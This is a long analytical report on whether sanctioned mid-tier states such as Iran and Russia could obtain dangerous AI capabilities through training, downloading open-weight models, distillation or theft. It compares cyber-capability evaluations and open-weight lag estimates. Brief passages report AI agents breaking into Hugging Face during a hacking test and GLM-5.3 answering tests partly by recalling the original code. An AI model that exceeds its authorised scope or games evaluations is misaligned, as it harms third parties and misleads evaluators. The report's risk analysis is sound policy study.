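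Scharre's price estimates also rest on the assumption that the restricted buyer can get as many old chips as it will pay for. He acknowledges that this ignores serious engineering problems. A state under sanctions may be limited more by the number of chips it can get than by money. On Scharre's curve, the largest training run of 2026 takes about 2.4e27 FLOP. A developer would need about 2.5 million A100s to finish that run in a hundred days at 35% utilisation. By 2030, better algorithms would reduce this to about 50,000.

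Scharre reports that Chinese firms had bought about 100,000 A800 and H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, before the United States banned those too in October 2023. China could therefore conceivably assemble a cluster of 50,000 older chips. A state that could gather only 5,000 would have to wait until about 2032 for algorithms to improve another tenfold, however much money it had.

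## The case that the leading developers remain the main source of danger

Scharre and Choussat ask when a state will be able to afford a given capability, while other writers ask who will have the most powerful systems at any given time and see little role for countries such as Russia and Iran. On this view, new dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest training runs, as they do in Pilz and colleagues' formal model. The few companies that can pay for those runs raise their spending faster than anyone else, keep their best methods secret and have begun to use their own models for research.

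Most of the catastrophes these writers worry about are larger than an attack on a power grid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the United States could lose the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in every field, or provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear. It also warns that neither country may win, because the AI could be beyond human control. Mid-tier states are not in this race. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts only the United States and China as places where companies develop frontier models.

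### Where new capabilities appear

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. The June edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called Anthropic's Mythos the most dangerous model in the world for cyber attack, with OpenAI close behind. That fits the first step of the argument. But officials also told Axios that much cheaper Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap faster than the agencies expected. Japan is outside the two frontier countries, so its progress suggests that a mid-tier country can get near the frontier, at least if it can buy American chips.

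A leading developer's models can also do damage without a hostile state being involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the attack in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

### Growing budgets

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025. They plan to spend 77% more in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of this is for AI, and much of the AI spending will go towards serving customers, so the increase is only a rough guide to how fast training budgets are growing.

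Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that the Apollo programme took 0.8% of American GDP at its peak, which would be about $244 billion a year today. They calculate that a government project with that budget could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times as large as Grok-3's, using computing power equal to about 27 million H100s. They do not predict such a project, but the four companies already plan to spend three times its yearly budget in 2026. A state with 5,000 A100s could manage about 4.5e24 FLOP in a hundred days, roughly 44,000 times less than the government project's training run.

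Chips are also distributed very unevenly. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the United States' share of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75% and China's at 15%. All other countries, including rich American allies, shared the remaining 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) forecasts that the American lead in large AI clusters will last at least six more years, partly because the United States dominates chip design and could block sales to projects that threatened it.

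If the leader's budget grows faster than the state's, the lag between them grows too. With costs falling fourfold a year, a state with $50 million stays about 2.2 years behind a leader with $1 billion as long as neither budget changes. If the leader's budget grows 77% a year while the state's stays the same, the leader's year-3 model costs $5.5 billion, and the state needs 3.4 years to match it. The general rule is:

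yearly growth of the lag = log(growth of leader's budget ÷ growth of state's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

In the example, the lag grows by about five months for every year that the trend continues.

However, the state still gets the year-0 model after 2.2 years, because the leader's extra spending does not make an old capability more expensive to reproduce. The spending only makes more dangerous capabilities appear sooner. It is good evidence that the leaders will stay ahead, but not that a state will have to wait longer for a particular weapon.

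Spending also cannot grow at this rate for long. If it kept growing 77% a year, the four companies would spend about $4 trillion in 2029, or 13% of today's American GDP. Once the leader's budget grows no faster than the state's, the lag stops growing, though it does not shrink.

### Secret methods and automated research

Better methods widen the gap only while the leaders can keep them secret. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growing secrecy to the commercial value of new methods and their potential for misuse. According to Segal, the leading companies hold most of the knowledge of how to build new models. Outsiders cannot measure what this private knowledge is worth. If published methods cut the compute needed for a given performance 2.8-fold a year and the leader's private methods cut it fourfold, a 20-fold gap would grow to 58-fold in three years, even if neither side bought another chip.

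Other researchers can make such discoveries independently, though, as DeepSeek did with a small cluster. A state such as Iran would need researchers as good as DeepSeek's, or would have to wait for someone else to publish.

If AI systems can do AI research themselves, the gap may grow much faster. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most of the bottlenecks in this research, the leader's advantage "can only grow" until the leader can overpower every other country. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, had already argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could decide a war. It compares such a war to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had 292 dead and Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000.

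The leading companies report rapid progress towards automated research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

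Both figures are self-reported by companies that benefit from appearing to be ahead, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

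Claude's share of the work also doesn't determine how much faster the research goes. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest continued at its old pace, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since Claude may also help with work it does not lead, or smaller if experiments have to wait for chips.

The claim that the lead can only grow therefore goes beyond the evidence. It also assumes that the results stay secret and that improvements do not become much harder to find. If a discovery made by an AI system leaks, a small developer benefits just as it would from a discovery made by a human.

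### Who says that these states hardly matter

In an essay covered by the January edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei comes close to saying that the leading developers remain the main source of danger. He ranks China first among those who might use powerful AI to seize or hold power, and he also lists AI companies, including his own. He considers undemocratic countries with large data centres but no leading developer a lesser risk than China. However, this ranking covers only the risk of seizing or holding power. He also warns that individuals with access to powerful AI could carry out an attack that kills millions. Such an attack would not require a frontier developer in the attacker's country.

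Others say that mid-tier states cannot catch up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says their chances in the race to superintelligence "are slim". Segal writes that they "will never be able to catch up" if new models keep requiring huge resources and AI systems can rapidly improve themselves. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against trying, because catching up with the United States "seems very hard". Segal is writing about the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, and the forum post is mainly about allied democracies. If those countries can't keep up, Russia and Iran are even less likely to, since they cannot lawfully buy the chips they would need.

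MIRI, a research group, wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. It thinks many of the problems that a country outside the agreement could cause would disappear if that country had no chips. In the extreme case, better algorithms might cancel out the compute advantage of the countries in the agreement, but MIRI expects this to take "many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state".

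Writers on cyber attacks and terrorism disagree with this view. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* lists Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as the "big four" adversaries of the West, and concludes that improving AI-assisted attacks increase the risk of escalation. The economist Kenneth Rogoff writes on interest.co.nz that it is "only a matter of time" before rogue states and terrorists try to use open models to make biological weapons.

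These writers contradict Segal less than it seems, because Segal asks who will build superintelligence, while Rogoff asks what a government could do with models that already exist. Iran could be a serious threat with existing models even if it plays no part in building superintelligence. The claim that mid-tier states hardly matter is much stronger for superintelligence than for biological weapons.

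### If progress reaches a ceiling

This argument assumes that spending more on compute keeps bringing useful gains. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. More compute can hardly improve them, so small developers have caught up. A program can also become more capable without becoming more useful. For example, one that only has to recognise a few spoken commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary.

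Advice on making a pathogen may have a ceiling of this second kind. Once a model gives complete and correct instructions, a more capable model would add little for an attacker who wants to make that pathogen. If the leader reaches that point with a $1 billion model in year 0, the state with $50 million matches it on this task after 2.2 years and stays level however much the leader spends.

A ceiling matters less in a direct contest, where a small advantage can decide the outcome. Pilz and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. Hacking may work similarly. They also point out that a leader with more chips can run many more copies of a model at once. A ceiling in cyber attack can therefore weaken the case that the leading developers remain the main source of danger less than a ceiling in biology would.

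A general plateau before AI can automate AI research would weaken the argument more, because it would remove one of the main reasons to expect the lead to keep growing. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concedes that the future becomes much harder to predict in that case. Weaker systems might still enable new military capabilities, including some that undermine nuclear deterrence.

### Harm from an older model

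An old capability can still do harm after the leading developers have built better models. They might use those models for defence, but their larger budgets and secret methods don't ensure that they will. This is the objection the view can't accommodate as long as it includes the claim that mid-tier states add little danger of any kind.

Those who see the leading developers as the main danger can still argue that harm caused by a mid-tier state would be small next to the loss of control over a superintelligence. That depends on how likely one thinks the larger catastrophe is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a mid-tier state causes an epidemic that kills 10 million people, which makes 500,000 expected deaths. If there is also a 5% chance that a leading developer's system kills all 8 billion people, the expected deaths from the leaders are 800 times as high. If that chance is only one in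 10,000, the expected deaths from the leaders are 800,000, which is close to the figure for the mid-tier state. People who agree completely about chips and budgets could therefore still disagree about whether a mid-tier state such as Iran matters.

### A laggard that takes more risks

A weaker developer may also do things the leading developers would refuse to do. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, imagines a government that believes superintelligence has a 95% chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Such a government "might be reckless enough to try it". The page itself argues that building superintelligence with present methods would be suicide and that national leaders who understood this would hold back. It notes that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies.

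The view holds despite this objection as long as the leaders keep racing. A reckless laggard reaches each dangerous level of capability after they do, so if that level is fatal, the leaders have probably already caused the disaster. The laggard adds risk mainly where the leaders passed a level safely by taking precautions that the laggard will not take.

If the leaders stop, however, the laggard can catch up. Pilz and colleagues warn that the gap could shrink if leading developers put safety before new capabilities, and that a pause is likely to work only while few others are close behind. With the budgets used above, the state would take 2.2 years to match a leader that had stopped, if costs kept falling fourfold a year. But the leaders do much of the research that lowers costs. If costs fell only 1.5-fold a year, catching up would take 7.4 years, which fits better with MIRI's expectation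 of many years.

During such a pause, mid-tier states would be one of the main problems. MIRI warns that a single incautious project could undo the restraint of every other country. It proposes denying chips to countries that stay outside the agreement and, if necessary, sabotaging their projects. The nuclear precedents it cites are mixed. North Korea built its weapons despite heavy sanctions, while other countries have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's programme, and the United States bombed it in June 2025. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would also deny AI chips to non-members, on the grounds that even one superintelligence built outside the treaty would be a grave danger. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* argues that such controls might not last, because better algorithms and chips could make these projects too small to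 monitor within a few years.

A country can also be dangerous because it is losing the race. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes laggards who realise that they will eventually suffer total defeat and attack the leader's AI programme while they still can. The paper's scenario is a war between superpowers, but Russia could start such a war too, however few AI chips it owns, because it has a large nuclear arsenal. The leaders' race would be the cause of the danger, and Russia would play a major part in it.

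## The case that states will download or copy models instead of training them

The arguments so far judge a mid-tier state by the training runs it can afford. Other writers think this overlooks an easier route, because another developer has usually paid for the training already. A state can download a published model, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or steal a model that its developer keeps closed.

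Saxe makes this argument about hacking in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and Mythos is the Anthropic model that Axios called the most dangerous in the world for cyber attack. Saxe worries more about GLM-5.2 because attackers can run it privately. A government would value that privacy too. Saxe expects criminal and "quasi-state" groups to manage teams of hacking agents that do much of the work of breaking into a network and spreading through it.

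When a state downloads a model, its own training budget hardly affects when it gets the capability. In the earlier example, a state with $50 million waited 2.2 years to match a leader's $1 billion model. If another company publishes an equally good model after six months, the state waits only six months. To train a model that good itself in the same six months, with costs falling fourfold a year, it would need $500 million.

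On this view, falling compute requirements still matter, but mainly because they help the company that publishes the model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. The capabilities Iran can obtain then depend on how closely companies like Z.ai and MiniMax can follow the leading developers, and on whether they keep giving their models away.

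### GLM-5.3

The best example so far is GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, launched it on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained it for this by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and tested its safety controls for two weeks before publishing the weights.

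*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this short delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using the models best at hacking. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai defended its choice on grounds of fairness, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too.

In September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that the model can build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. An exploit is a program that uses a security flaw to make other software do what the attacker wants. On ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and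 Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The two are practically tied, since equally good models making independent attempts would differ by six or more over half the time by chance.

On a second test, which Anthropic keeps private, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos scored 6% and that two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 also scored zero. Four and six successes are far too few to rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos, but they suggest that both can sometimes take full control of a target program, which the other four models can do very rarely or not at all.

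Using such a model can also be very cheap. In another of Anthropic's tests, which Kumari describes, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computer time and 20 minutes of human attention. (Running many copies of the full model takes a lot of chips, which is a separate problem for a state under sanctions.)

Anthropic sells closed models and has called for regulation, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones. But the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rates GLM-5.3 highly. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the National Institute of Standards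 and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, put the model about four months behind the leading American systems.

The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, which requires many steps that depend on each other. The model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. GLM-5.3 therefore seems closer to the leading models at writing an exploit than at carrying out a long attack.

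Irregular also found a reason to distrust some test scores. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 reached the answer partly by using code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original can spot what has changed, but an attacker looking for real flaws usually has no clean version to compare with. Scores on such tests probably overstate what the model could do against unfamiliar software, such as a power plant's control system. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this effect doesn't necessarily make GLM-5.3 look closer to those models than it is.

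Attackers already use open-weight models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get round its safeguards (NIST, 2026).

### How far behind published models are

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, evaluators usually take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first matched it. If GLM-5.2 came out in June and matches a closed model from February, the lag is four months. Estimates from several groups range from three to eight months.

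Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of capability. It originally found an average lag of three months on this index, and now puts the lag at four months for the period since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone, based on GLM-5.3.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also concentrates on cyber. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts those models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI has assessed several Chinese models, and its longest estimated lag is eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber and with the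 older GPT-5.2 overall.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier average | leading models | general capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | leading models | general capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | separate cyber tasks | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | attacks on simulated networks | about 7 months |
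| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall capability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall capability | 8 months |
| NIST, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | cyber | about 4 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes two kinds of test that AISI gave GLM-5.2. On the first, a set of 70 separate tasks such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On the second, which includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios, and AISI can't tell whether a model fails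 because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Irregular's results for GLM-5.3 are similar.

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's separate tasks, which puts it about five months behind, but CAISI's overall estimate is eight months. A state would presumably download the best model available for its purpose, so the lag of the leading open-weight model is more informative than an average.

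The disagreement between Epoch AI and CAISI about GLM-5.3 is harder to explain, since both figures are for cyber. A lag of six to seven months from August puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February 2026, while a lag of four months puts it level with those of April. The Decoder reports that two April models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded. If GLM-5.3 scores slightly above these models on one collection of tests and slightly below them on another, the estimated lag can change by two or three months. Anthropic's tests, which put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, fit CAISI's figure better.

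These figures conflict on whether cyber skill spreads more slowly than other abilities. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cyber than in general capability, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. None of the figures covers biology. A general lag of four months makes a similar delay plausible for advice on pathogens, but that is an inference rather than a measurement. Ding and Anderson quote Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, who expects models' biological abilities to reach a dangerous level soon.

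The differences between the estimates matter little for a mid-tier state, because a lag of four or eight months is much shorter than the 2.2 years that the state in the example needs to train an equally good model. The estimates count from a closed model's release or announcement, but its developer has usually had it for some time before that, so the leader's real head start is somewhat longer.

### What a weaker developer can copy

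Whether the lag stays this short depends partly on how well companies with little compute can copy those with a lot. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference through greater efficiency: inventing better techniques, reproducing the leaders' techniques, or using the leaders' models to improve its own. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the weaker developer more than the leader.

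Epoch AI thinks the companies with the most compute are more likely to find the next improvement. Most of the compute at AI companies goes into experiments, so the leaders can try more ideas and test whether they work at scale. They can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A shortage of chips can push researchers towards risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has come up with several good ones, but weaker developers probably don't have an overall advantage in invention.

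Reproducing a known technique is easier than inventing one, since the leader has already shown that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the protein program, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of the first one, OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4e24 FLOP to train, compared with perhaps 4e25 for o1, though Epoch AI calls the o1 figure speculative. The cluster of 5,000 old A100 chips mentioned earlier could train R1 in about a hundred days. That excludes the experiments DeepSeek ran to learn how to train it, and Z.ai and MiniMax still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. The leaders also read what smaller companies publish, so they benefit from copying techniques too. Epoch AI doubts that reproduction can make up for a tenfold gap.

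The third method, distillation, helps the weaker developer most. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers for distillation. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation cuts the compute needed to match a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly on distilled data, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving.

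Suppose distillation cuts the cost of training by a factor of four for the state in the example. Its $50 million then buys what $200 million would have bought, and the wait for a $1 billion model falls from 2.2 years to about 14 months. If distillation cut the cost by a factor of ten, the wait would be six months, about the same as the lag of published models. On Epoch AI's estimate, distillation is therefore a useful fallback, but a state that can download an equally good model gains little by copying one.

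A state can also combine the two routes by downloading one model and training it on the answers of another. DeepSeek did this when it used R1's answers to train a set of smaller models that the Chinese company Alibaba had already published. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this training. By the usual formula, training a model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes less than 8e20 FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in about six hours. The training takes so little compute only because Alibaba had already pre-trained the smaller models and DeepSeek had already trained R1.

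How much ability survives depends on the task and the size of the copy:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled copy | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled copy | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled copy | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, MATH is a set of easier mathematics problems, and GPQA is a test of advanced science. The smallest copy still solves most of the MATH problems, but it gets less than half the original model's score on GPQA, where guessing among the four answers would give 25%. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models, which Epoch AI also treats as distilled, are often worse at tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

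Copying would help a state more with some weapons than with others. Epoch AI expects much larger savings for a developer that cares only about a narrow ability, and a state might be content with a model that only finds flaws in one kind of software. Advice on biology draws on broad scientific knowledge, which small copies tend to lose. The ability to carry out a long cyber attack is also difficult to copy, because a model usually learns to work through many dependent steps by trial and error in simulated environments, as GLM-5.3 did, and a state would have to build those environments itself.

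### Theft

A state could steal the leading developer's best model instead of waiting for someone to publish an equivalent. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The difficulty is getting past the developer's security.

A government that stole a model would get no help from the engineers who built it. It would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret, so the published lags would not reflect it. Those lags measure how long a capability takes to become available to everyone, and a state with good spies may have it months earlier.

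### Whether companies keep publishing

The download route depends on decisions that a mid-tier state doesn't control. Among open-weight models with reported scores on Anthropic's private test, only GLM-5.3 scored above zero. The others, including Kimi K3, scored zero, so states could download a model with a nonzero score only because one company chose to publish it. Companies also change their minds about publishing. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. The Chinese company Baidu switched from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1.

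The Chinese government may decide whether the country's developers can keep releasing open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control in a July speech. Webster concluded in August that China had not yet settled how to balance them.

Two months later, on 16 October, the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register transfers of these technologies immediately, before the controls take effect, which no earlier revision of the list had required. More than half of the 40 concern AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft covers models that took 1e26 FLOP to train,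 have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models trained on data that China considers important to its security, economy or public order.

The draft would not end open publication. It exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing is letting models flow freely for now while making clear that it can stop them. The public consultation ran until 15 November.

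Chinese companies have already become more cautious. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. If others follow, the lag in cyber could grow even while published models keep improving at everything else. A state could try to restore the missing skills by training a downloaded model further, but it would need some of the expertise that Z.ai used on GLM-5.3.

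These restrictions would not necessarily apply to Russia or Iran as they would to everyone else. Unlike open publication, which gives a model to every country at once, a licensing system would let Beijing refuse most foreigners and still supply a government it wanted to help. That government would then depend on Chinese goodwill instead of a company's publishing policy, an arrangement that might suit Russia better than Iran.

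A state that has already downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it whatever China decides. That may be enough for a task that doesn't get harder over time, such as exploiting unpatched flaws in old industrial software. But published models are always somewhat old, and an older model is much less useful if defenders have already used stronger ones to fix those flaws.

The models that states can download may also fall further behind the leading ones. Epoch AI expects the compute gap between American and Chinese companies to persist or widen over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while China lacks advanced chips. It quotes Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that the capability gap might be growing. There is little sign of this yet in cyber, where most of the evidence lies. AISI's figures there show the gap narrowing, and GLM-5.3 came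 out after Tang spoke.

The leaders could also make copying harder by restricting access to their closed models. In June 2026 the American government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Blocking access stops outsiders from distilling a model, but the suspension also gave foreign customers a reason to switch to Chinese models they could run themselves.

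Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, for use in defence, which must have made the model hard to distil. Yet less than five months after Anthropic announced it, Z.ai published a model that performed about as well on ExploitBench. Z.ai's model may have learned from other closed models, and similar results on one test don't show that the two are equal overall. But withholding a model doesn't stop a company with far less compute from reaching some of the same abilities soon afterwards.

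If publishing and distillation both stopped, a mid-tier state would keep the models it already had but would have to steal or train anything better. With the budget and costs used above, it would again wait more than two years for each new capability. The wait would probably be even longer, because the open models and published methods that now help outsiders cut costs would also stop improving.

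## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

The wait of more than two years assumes that the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, with better methods and data contributing roughly a factor of three. The factor of three is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and two recent sets of experiments gave rates below 3-fold.

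The estimates differ so much partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure how well a model predicts text after pre-training, and others how well the finished model does on tests. Some include models that learned from a stronger model's answers. The estimates also depend on whether researchers track the average developer or the most efficient one.

### Two ways to measure the fall

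The simplest way to measure how fast the requirement falls is to choose a level of performance, list the models that have reached it in order of release, and note each one that used less training compute than all earlier ones. If the first model used 1e25 FLOP and the lowest figure two years later is 1e23, the requirement has fallen tenfold a year.

Hernandez and Brown applied this idea to image recognition in 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. They rebuilt 15 well-known programs and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best program of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. The earlier estimate for image recognition, a halving every nine months, comes from a different method.

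The measured fall in compute also depends on the capability level chosen. Early methods could reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better methods appear to save little. A hard target might have required an enormous amount of compute with early methods, so newer methods get nearly all the credit for reaching it.

The other method is to fit an equation relating performance to compute and release date across many models. This uses models at every level of performance, but the estimate can be far off if the equation is wrong.

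### Lower loss in pre-training

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text. Their preferred equation is, in simplified form:

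loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

The constants A, B, α and β are estimated from the data. Newer methods get more out of each parameter and token, so the effective numbers of parameters and tokens grow each year even if the actual numbers stay the same. Suppose that after a year each parameter is as useful as 1.5 were before, and each token as useful as 1.8. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a given amount of compute would then achieve what previously took 2.7 times as much.

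The total of 2.7-fold a year is their central estimate, but the split between parameters and tokens is only an illustration. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year. They tried about 90 versions of the equation. Combining the ten best gave a similar central figure but a much wider interval, from 1.6-fold to about 250-fold a year. Scharre's cost projection uses the 8.4-month figure, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still pools it with three other estimates.

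The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Compute also grew over the same years that methods improved, so their effects are hard to separate.

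Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are cautious about extending the trend. The trend implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but they did not observe even a 10,000-fold saving. They say they have no compelling evidence that a developer could make an extremely small model match a much larger one by applying every modern innovation.

Their data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they leave out the reasoning models that followed and anything else developers have learned about post-training.

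### Higher scores after further training

A government that wants a model for hacking cares about what the finished model can do, so test scores are more relevant than loss. However, a single test is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50% on it, and the expected score rises towards 100% the further the model's capability exceeds the difficulty. This makes it possible to compare a weak model with a strong one even if they have no tests in common.

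They relate capability to training compute like this:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

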